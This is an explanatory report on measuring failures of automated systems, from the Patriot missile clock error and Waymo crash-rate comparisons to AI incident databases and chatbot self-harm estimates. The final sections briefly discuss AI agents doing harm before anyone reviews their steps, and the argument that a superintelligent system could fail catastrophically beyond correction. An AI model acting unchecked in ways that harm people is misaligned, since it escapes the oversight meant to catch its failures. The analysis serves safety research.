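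In 1991 the United States used an automated defence against ballistic missiles in a real war, though on a far smaller scale. The clock error that let a Scud through at Dhahran was tiny at first. The Patriot's binary value for one tenth, which it used to convert its clock count to seconds, stopped after 23 places and so was too small by about 0.0000000954. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, so the error grows to

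**3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.**

This matches the figure in the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The report's table converts it to a shift of 687 metres in the area where the radar looked for the missile, which implies a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed given in the report's text, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the Patriot to track the missile. Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot lost its target at a shift of 50%, which took about 20 hours to build up, so by 100 hours the shift was five times the limit.

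The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). The General Accounting Office says it reached Dhahran on 26 February. Both dates can be right if the software took two days to get to Dhahran after arriving in the country.

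Much of this fits Parnas's argument. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours. In the Gulf it stayed in one place and faced missiles more than twice as fast as the targets it was built for. The Army changed the software six times during the conflict, the kind of field repair that Parnas said made software reliable. Repairing this defect took slightly more than two weeks, whereas a nuclear war would have allowed about half an hour for repairs.

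The Army also nearly missed the evidence. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but the Israelis used them.

### Friendly aircraft and autonomous weapons

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and the plane's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust it. The board recommended giving them more control.

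How common these failures look depends on whether they are counted per engagement or per mission. The Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 20,000 for each plane lost to a Patriot. The rate per engagement is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the system's advice to fire, while the rate per mission is more useful to a pilot.

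Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, used the Patriot losses in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) to argue for caution about weapons that choose their own targets. Like Parnas and Borning, he reasoned that nobody can test a complex system in every situation it will meet in war, especially when an enemy is trying to confuse it. He added that a soldier may notice a mistake and stop, while an autonomous weapon may repeat the mistake until someone intervenes or the weapon runs out of ammunition. Every copy of the weapon may also make the same mistake.

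Scharre considered the objection that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents, as the US Navy does with nuclear submarines. He replied that these organisations depend on experienced people who notice problems and adapt, and that full autonomy would remove those people. The submarines also operate every day, whereas an air defence system may be used little in real combat before the battle that matters.

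The roboticist Ronald Arkin had earlier argued that machines should be compared with human soldiers, who also kill civilians and their own comrades, sometimes out of fear or anger. A machine could therefore save lives without being perfect. This is a fair objection to arguments that list only the machines' mistakes. But to show that machines do better, Arkin's supporters would need error rates for people and machines in similar battles, including the rare ones in which every copy of a weapon could fail at once.

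## Crash reports from driverless cars

Error rates for human drivers and driverless cars can be compared in city driving, at least for one company, though nobody has comparable rates for soldiers and autonomous weapons. A federal order requires operators of driverless cars to report their crashes, and Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, also publishes how many miles its cars drive.

### The federal reporting order

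The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order covers driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. It requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The current reporting criteria are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

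| Result of the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the next month | No report |
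| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Until the reporting order was amended in June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports. A fall in the number of reports after that month is therefore poor evidence that the cars became safer. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

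In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), commenters had asked for data on mileage and near misses, and for independent checks of the reports. The agency refused because it uses the order to find defects, not to compare companies. It plans to write the order into its regulations.

Crash records are much less complete for driver-assistance systems, because most cars with these systems belong to private owners and a manufacturer may never hear about a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by late 2024, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. But Tesla also had more cars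 with driver assistance on the road than its competitors and collected more data from them.

### California's disengagement reports

In the 2010s California began requiring companies that tested automated cars to report their miles and their disengagements, which are occasions when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

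These rankings are unreliable even though the miles are known, because each company decides which takeovers to count. Apple counted more than 76,000 up to mid-2018, several per mile. It then began counting only "important" ones and reported 28 in the next 56,000 miles. The cars can't have improved that much in a few months.

A company will also have more disengagements if it tests on crowded streets rather than quiet roads, or if it tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. Publishing the counts therefore gives companies a reason to choose easy routes or intervene late. Crashes are more objective, although people still have to decide which ones are worth reporting.

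### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

The most recent independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They started with 1,692 reports filed under the federal order from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, did not involve the automation or were not real crashes, which left 736 usable cases.

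Waymo's cars accounted for 372 of these incidents while driving without a person at the wheel. They drove about 50 million miles that way, or 7.4 incidents per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. At face value, the driverless cars crashed almost twice as often.

Waymo had to report every scrape, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police. Researchers can correct for this difference in reporting by adding the missing human crashes. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, they multiply the recorded number by 1.5. Waymo's researchers have used this method, which assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor incidents in Waymo's reports.

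Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor incidents from Waymo's side. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They also didn't treat every tow as a sign of a serious crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that, across all operators, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, although the automated car was usually the one standing still when it was hit. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

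This left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, but Waymo would match the human rate, at about 203 crashes, only if they had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they excluded, or 45%. Police were involved in some way in 16% of the discarded incidents across all operators. If the same share of Waymo's discarded incidents were counted as crashes, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

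Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues also removed freeway crashes and miles from the figures for human drivers. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would probably have biased the comparison against Waymo.

The table gives the rates for the main types of crash.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
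|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39% (26–59%) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 15% (6–40%) |
| Pedestrian struck or involved | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 24% (3–169%) |
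| Cyclist involved | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |

Waymo's cars were probably hit from behind less often than human drivers were, though the uncertainty interval just includes an equal rate. They should have been hit more often if, as critics sometimes suspect, driverless cars commonly brake abruptly and the drivers who run into them get the blame.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. This may be partly because San Franciscans report fewer of their minor crashes. Human drivers in the two cities had almost the same rate of injury crashes, yet Phoenix had nearly twice as many recorded crashes overall. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage and California's was $1,000. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was about 81% lower in Phoenix and 76% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's overall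 rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that is based on two crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo staff wrote many of the earlier studies. One found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers had over 7.1 million miles. Another, over 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 82% fewer injuries to cyclists, according to a summary by Waymo. Authors with a stake in the result can choose the outcomes and the benchmark that suit them. The IIHS study is useful partly because its authors had no such stake, and its result was more favourable to Waymo than the 55% figure. It can't confirm the result for cyclists, because with only three crashes the true rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers.

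Independent researchers still depend on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of crashes. Waymo also decides what its public safety page displays, and in June 2025 it changed the page to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). The change is well justified, because people rarely fail to report a crash that sets off an airbag, but it leaves fewer crashes to count. Waymo claims 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury through June 2026, or 55 fewer. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only three crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

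Empty cars also make injuries less likely. Nobody was in the car in 48% of Waymo's 64 crashes. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a fairly serious crash injures someone. Slower roads may explain some of the remaining difference. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of the crashes of human-driven cars, but nobody outside the company has data on how many miles its cars drive on roads with each speed limit.

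Another complaint is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right benchmark if a robotaxi ride replaces an average trip, but a careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern safety equipment. Drivers of new cars are not necessarily careful drivers, but Waymo's advantage was almost as large against these better-equipped cars.

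These rates don't apply to other companies, which publish little or no mileage data. Jang instead compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage but can't measure how often crashes happen. The data cover 828 incidents from all operators between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was similar, at one to seven, but far less certain.

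### Predicting crashes from miles

Knowing the mileage makes it possible to predict the number of crashes and then check the prediction. In 2023 Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.75 per million miles. In 2024 they drove about 40 million miles, which at the 2023 rate would have meant 70 such crashes. The actual count of 47 is consistent with that rate, because a rate based on only 16 crashes is uncertain enough to allow anything from about 40 to 110.

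The prediction assumes that the cars keep driving in much the same conditions. The 2021–2024 rates cover fifty million miles on city streets, so they could not reveal how the cars would behave on freeways, where Waymo later began driving. In July 2026, Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

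### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are too rare for a small fleet to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, using the more exact value of 2.996 for the 3, the distance is

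**2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.**

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before they sold rides to the public, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive enough miles. Waymo's experience supports this, because most of its miles come from its ride service.

Waymo's city-by-city figures add up to 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. At the end of March, Waymo (2026) had put the total at more than 220 million, so its cars were driving about 50 million miles every three months and must have passed 275 million in July.

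*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a more recent death rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the target to about 224 million miles. Those miles also have to be free of deaths, and at least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo car, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo.

Whether to count these deaths depends on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues count every human-driven vehicle in a fatal crash, whoever was at fault, and find about 2.2 such vehicles per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in the same cities. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, Waymo's cars could have been in no more than one, and two falls just short. There is already strong evidence that Waymo's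 cars cause fewer injuries, but not that they cause fewer deaths, and measuring their fatal crash rate precisely will take several hundred million more miles.

### Why testing missed the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car that stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them, found about 20 similar cases that autumn.

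Waymo updated its software in November and filed a formal recall in December, covering about 3,000 cars. A recall for a software defect is mostly paperwork, since the company sends the repair to the cars over the air. The repair was incomplete, and the Austin school district reported more cases after the November update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

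None of this would have shown up in the crash record, because the federal order covers only crashes, and passing a bus without hitting anyone isn't one. NHTSA also relies on complaints and news reports, and this defect shows why it needs them. The number of reported violations also depends on Austin's cameras, since a city without them could have had as many violations and reported almost none.

Road testing could have missed the defect for the same reason. If a company judges its software mainly by collisions and near misses, a car that passes a bus when no child is crossing looks like a success. Someone has to check whether the car obeyed the bus's signals, including when the bus is at an awkward angle or its stop sign is partly hidden.

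Simulation has a similar limit. *TeraSim* (2025) explains that many simulators replay scenarios engineers defined in advance, so they can miss situations nobody thought of. TeraSim generates varied traffic instead. In about 6,000 runs, it found that one open-source driving program crashed around 2,000 times as often per mile as a human driver. But even this kind of simulator would miss the school bus problem if it counted only collisions.

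The oversight looks only slightly worse in hindsight than it was. Engineers did not need a past failure to think of stopping for a school bus, since it is in every American driving test. But they may not have anticipated how many ways a bus can be parked, which would also help explain why the first repair fell short.

### What Cruise left out of its report

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

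Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which employees already knew about. Because the defect was in what the car did after the collision, the reports omitted it. Anyone who read them would have thought that a human driver had caused the injuries and the Cruise car had merely been unable to stop in time.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme that December.

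The omission would have changed any study of causes or severity, but not a crash rate, because the crash counts once either way. Ordinary reports show no sign of dishonesty, but they have the same weakness because the operator writes the description. Jang used a language model to classify, from the descriptions, which vehicle had hit the other. Of 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that it was the automated car, the model identified that car in only 7. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description didn't mention the airbag.

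NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each late, incomplete or untruthful report, and it compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. In 2026 it declined to require independent verification, partly because that would delay the reports. These checks are probably good enough for counting crashes, since a serious collision on a city street usually has witnesses. The cause of a crash is harder to check, because the best evidence is often in the car's own video and logs, which the operator holds.

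## AI incident databases and the forecasts drawn from them

Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes its mileage. Most other AI systems have no comparable public measure of use, so people who want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous have mostly counted news stories. In 2016, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used such stories to forecast that AI failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious.

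### A timeline of 16 failures

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 failures between 1959 and 2016. One entry is a phone assistant that was told "call me an ambulance" and began calling its user Ambulance. Another is a robot that killed a man in a car factory. The list leaves out hacking and other deliberate acts and includes only the first failure of each kind. Ten of the 16 entries are from 2015 and 2016, and the paper describes the trend as exponential.

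Much of that trend probably comes from how Yampolskiy made the list. He thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people asked in 2016 will mostly remember recent news. Some older cases that seem to fit the rules are missing. The list gives 1983 for the first false warning of a nuclear attack, but Borning had described one from 1960, when a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. It dates the factory death to 2015, but MacKenzie had found fatal robot accidents from before 1993.

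A list of first occurrences also can't measure frequency, because it leaves out repeats of a failure but gains an entry the first time a new kind of product fails. The entries don't become steadily more serious over time either. The most dangerous is the nuclear false alarm of 1983, while the 2016 entries include a Go program that lost a game.

Yampolskiy (2018) repeated the forecast in a journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, and called the work a first attempt at a public dataset of AI failures. This version had several dozen entries.

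### From narrow systems to superintelligent ones

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw a general rule from their list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They use it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, that AI doctors will make mistakes no human doctor would, and that a Mars robot will fall into a crater. They then extend the argument to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people:

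1. A general AI can do everything that narrow systems do, so it will fail in all the ways they fail, and in new ways when those failures combine.
2. When a narrow system fails, the damage is usually tolerable and engineers can try again. A single failure of a superintelligent system could kill everyone.
3. Every safety mechanism eventually fails.
4. A superintelligent system would need a mechanism that never fails, so nobody can make one permanently safe.

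Whether a system will "eventually" fail depends on how its risk changes over time. A system with a constant 1% chance of failing each year has about a 95% chance of failing within 300 years. If engineers instead halve the risk every year, the chance that it ever fails is at most 2%. A list of past failures can't show which case is closer to the truth. Even where the rule holds, it means only that a system will fail at least once, which is no reason to expect failures to become more frequent.

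The first step is also doubtful, because a more general system can avoid a narrow one's mistakes. Current chatbots, for example, correctly interpret a request for an ambulance. The second step doesn't come from the list, since people recovered from all 16 failures, and adding more chatbot blunders wouldn't strengthen or weaken it. This step resembles Parnas's argument about missile defence, that nobody could test the software realistically beforehand or repair it in time afterwards.

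### Which software failures count as AI failures

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) include a failure if the software was applying intelligence "in even the narrowest sense", on purpose or by accident. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also include failures of ordinary software that is close enough to AI to suggest how AI might fail. They use such a wide rule because, they argue, people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it works.

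The inclusion rule covers the Therac-25, a design flaw in Intel's chips, and a digital exchange that lost $137 million when the only person with the master password died. It also covers Chinese censorship software because many Western observers would consider the results harmful, although the software did what its makers intended and so didn't fail by the usual definition.

Scott and Yampolskiy wanted to help engineers sort and respond to failures, and a broad rule for what counts as an AI failure does little harm for that purpose. It causes problems when someone counts cases over time. The same rule would admit much of Neumann's list, which goes back to the 1970s, yet nearly all of Scott and Yampolskiy's examples are from 2016 to 2019. Anyone who applies a broad rule mainly to recent news will find that failures are increasing. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had already noted that if any program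 with an "if statement" counts as AI, the list could grow almost without limit.

### What would test the forecast

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predict that the frequency and severity of AI failures will rise in proportion to the systems' capability, but they don't say how to measure capability. "Frequency" is also ambiguous, since it could mean failures per year or failures per use, and one can rise while the other falls. A fair test would define a failure in advance and then count failures, uses and injuries for the same systems every year.

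Most of those numbers are private. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the most direct way to get them is from the organisations that run the systems. Useful records would include near misses, where somebody caught a failure before it did harm.

Without such data, researchers can at least work out how much the missing events could change a result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski, which calculates the result under the most extreme assumptions about the unrecorded events. Suppose 20% of recorded failures caused an injury one year and 40% did the next. If half of all failures go unrecorded, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 60% in the first year and from 20% to 70% in the second, so the share may have fallen. If only a tenth go unrecorded, the ranges are 18–28%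 and 36–46%, so the share must have risen. Almost certainly, much more than half of AI failures go unrecorded.

### How the two main databases gather reports

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article in their ordinary reading and send it in, though some search for cases or set up keyword alerts. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident or one already in the database.

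The database's editors have to recognise when different reports describe the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline said that 54 workers had been treated, and another said that 24 had gone to hospital. In the data that Russo and colleagues used, 3,805 reports described 815 incidents. They propose a program that ranks existing incidents by how similar they are in meaning to a new report, which would save the editors some searching.

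The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. It takes groups of articles from a news service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated stories. Each group covers a four-day window, so a lawsuit or follow-up story months later can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also includes general articles about a type of harm.

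These differences greatly affect the totals. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles reduced these 85 entries to four individual cases.

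*Whose Risks Count?* merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and found 9,001 separate incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, an average of about 840 a year. Recent years are well above that average. The study's count for companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission rose from roughly 50 a quarter in 2021 to roughly 100 in the first half of 2026. In the AI Incident Database, incidents involving generative AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

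### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to reach a public database. The table applies these filters to two of the paper's examples, a fatal robotaxi crash and a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes.

| Filter | Robotaxi crash | Credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Witnesses see it | Each applicant sees one refusal and cannot see the pattern |
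| Attribution | The car has no driver | Applicants may not know that a model was involved |
| Recording | The police and the company write reports | Only the lender has the files |
| Disclosure | A regulator investigates and reporters call | The lender has no reason to tell anyone |
| Capture | Contributors read about it | Any story may be in a language they don't read |
| Scope | A clear case of harm by an AI system | Editors may not see a discrete event |

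An event must pass all six filters to enter the database, so the probabilities of passing each one multiply. If one kind of event is three times as likely as another to pass each filter, it is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to be recorded. Modest differences at each stage can therefore make a common harm look rare in the database.

The events most likely to enter an AI incident database are sudden, new and obviously due to AI, with a victim who speaks English and has the means to complain. Discrimination that ends in a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow or widely spread harm has little chance, especially in poorer countries. Fraud often goes unrecorded because victims don't disclose it. In older American surveys, about 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

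Two of these selection effects can change over time and create a false trend. As reporters become more interested in AI, they cover events they would once have ignored, and they may mention an algorithm they would once have left out. Interest in AI tends to grow along with its use, so their effects on the count are hard to separate. The count could also level off while harm continues to grow, if most new chatbot users live in countries whose newspapers the contributors can't read.

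### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid the filters when they estimated that the share of bad answers to Americans seeking help over suicide or self-harm fell from 60% in 2024 to a third in 2025, even as the number of such answers grew. The estimate has three steps:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were American, and ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI sites was between 75% and 60%. This implies that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million to 243 million.
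2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. Based on OpenAI's grading of its own models, 60% of answers were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million conversations with bad answers in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

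Each step of the estimate depends on a large assumption. It applies a single figure from late 2025, 0.15%, to every month and every company, so the threefold rise in conversations reflects only the rise in users. It would miss any increase in how readily people in distress turn to chatbots. It also assumes one such conversation per user per week. OpenAI graded conversations that it described as challenging, and models presumably do better on ordinary ones, so both totals for bad answers may be too high. OpenAI published no grades for models older than GPT-4o, and the estimate has none for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and often designed to agree with them.

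The yearly totals also don't show that, on the same assumptions, bad answers reached about 650,000 a month in July 2025 and then fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

The researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", which means that exposure is growing while harm per exposure is falling, and give this label a weight of 58.6%. This weight is not the probability that chatbots improved. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate was probably within a factor of two of the truth, and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. With those margins, there is about an 82% chance that harm per exposure fell and a 14% chance that it rose, with the rest too close to call.

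The method then sets aside extra weight for "unclassifiable". It subtracts 14% from 82% and divides the remaining 68% or so between the two directions in the ratio 82 to 14. This gives "mitigating" about 59%. The margins are rough guesses. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the weight on "mitigating" would drop to about 39%.

The AI Incident Database contributed little to this estimate. Of its 12 matching entries for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were summaries of a wider problem. The 12 entries represent about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations, depending on how one reads the summaries.

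### Comparing incidents with use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts a similar comparison for all of the most advanced AI. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts they banned. Its usage index combines users, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. With any one source left out, the fall was still between 69% and 89%.

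The sources' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share serious problems. The number of banned accounts depends on how hard a company looks for misuse as well as on how much misuse there is. According to the report itself, growing under-reporting of routine failures probably outweighs the effect of greater public attention. If so, under-reporting accounts for part of the 80% fall. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the figures per message fell by only about an eighth. Better detection could explain why that fall is so small.

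Driverless cars should be an easier case, since operators must report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and "mitigating" gets a weight of 91%. But the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts in June 2025, which would have lowered the 2025 rate even if the cars had driven no better.

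### Harm from systems that worked as designed

Two 2026 studies suggest that many incidents in the databases stem from how people use, deploy or govern AI rather than from the AI malfunctioning. *Whose Risks Count?* classified 43% of its 9,001 incidents under malicious use and only 13% under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examined 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Its coders attributed 59% to the way people deployed or governed the system, 22% to misuse and 15% to technical failures of the model. The coders often disagreed about the causes, so these percentages are provisional.

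In one case, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates. The app did what its makers intended, and the girls it harmed had never used it. By contrast, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Only the detector fits the rule that an AI designed to do X will fail to do X. Reported incidents involving children rose sharply after 2020 and again after 2022, but part of the increase came from malicious use, which Yampolskiy's timeline excluded.

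Companies disclose far too few incidents to show how many the press misses. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies must make to the SEC about risks that matter to investors, and found that companies had reported only 33 of the incidents. A longer list, compiled independently of the press, would allow an estimate. If companies listed 100 incidents and reporters had covered 60 of them, the press would seem to catch about 60% of such events.

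For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed even a general risk of that type, either before the event or in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The filings therefore omit many of the diffuse harms that the press also misses. The study also had to leave out OpenAI, a private company linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

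### How the forecast has fared

The number of harmful events per year has almost certainly grown since 2016. If use rose 19-fold in two years, harm per use would have had to fall by 95% to keep the number level. In the insurance report's main comparison, it fell by about 80%. This part of the forecast was right, but making it required only expecting AI to become popular.

The claim that failures would increase in proportion to capability looks wrong if it means failures per use. Chatbots and driverless cars both became more capable, and their rates of harm fell, according to the available estimates. Each estimate is weak, for the reasons given above, but a rise proportional to capability should have been large enough to appear in at least one of them.

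*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst AI incidents are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. That could happen simply because there are more incidents, even if the typical one is no more serious. If one incident in 1,000 is fatal, the chance of at least one fatal incident is about 10% among 100 incidents and 86% among 2,000. More people may well be dying in AI incidents, but the databases can't show whether a larger share of failures is deadly.

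Falling failure rates are weak evidence about the forecast for superintelligent systems. Developers achieved them partly by noticing and repairing failures, as OpenAI did when it measured bad answers about suicide and released models that gave fewer. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that developers would get no second attempt with a superintelligent system. If they are right, a good record of learning from small failures offers little protection, unless smaller failures come before the disastrous one and people recognise them in time.

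## Published incidents involving AI agents

Small failures are useful as warnings only if somebody notices them, which can take months with AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* defines an agent as an AI system that accomplishes tasks by interacting with the world on its own. It might search the web, run a program or buy something, then use the result to choose its next step. Nobody has to approve each step, so an agent can do harm before anyone reads what it has done. Most of the detailed public accounts come from the companies that build agents or from users who post screenshots.

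### Misbehaviour with no faulty line of code

Investigators of the Ariane 5 accident could identify the calculation that failed, but an AI agent's misbehaviour often can't be traced to any line of code. An agent consists of a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and ordinary code that connects the model to tools such as a web browser. The agent can misbehave even when all of that code is correct.

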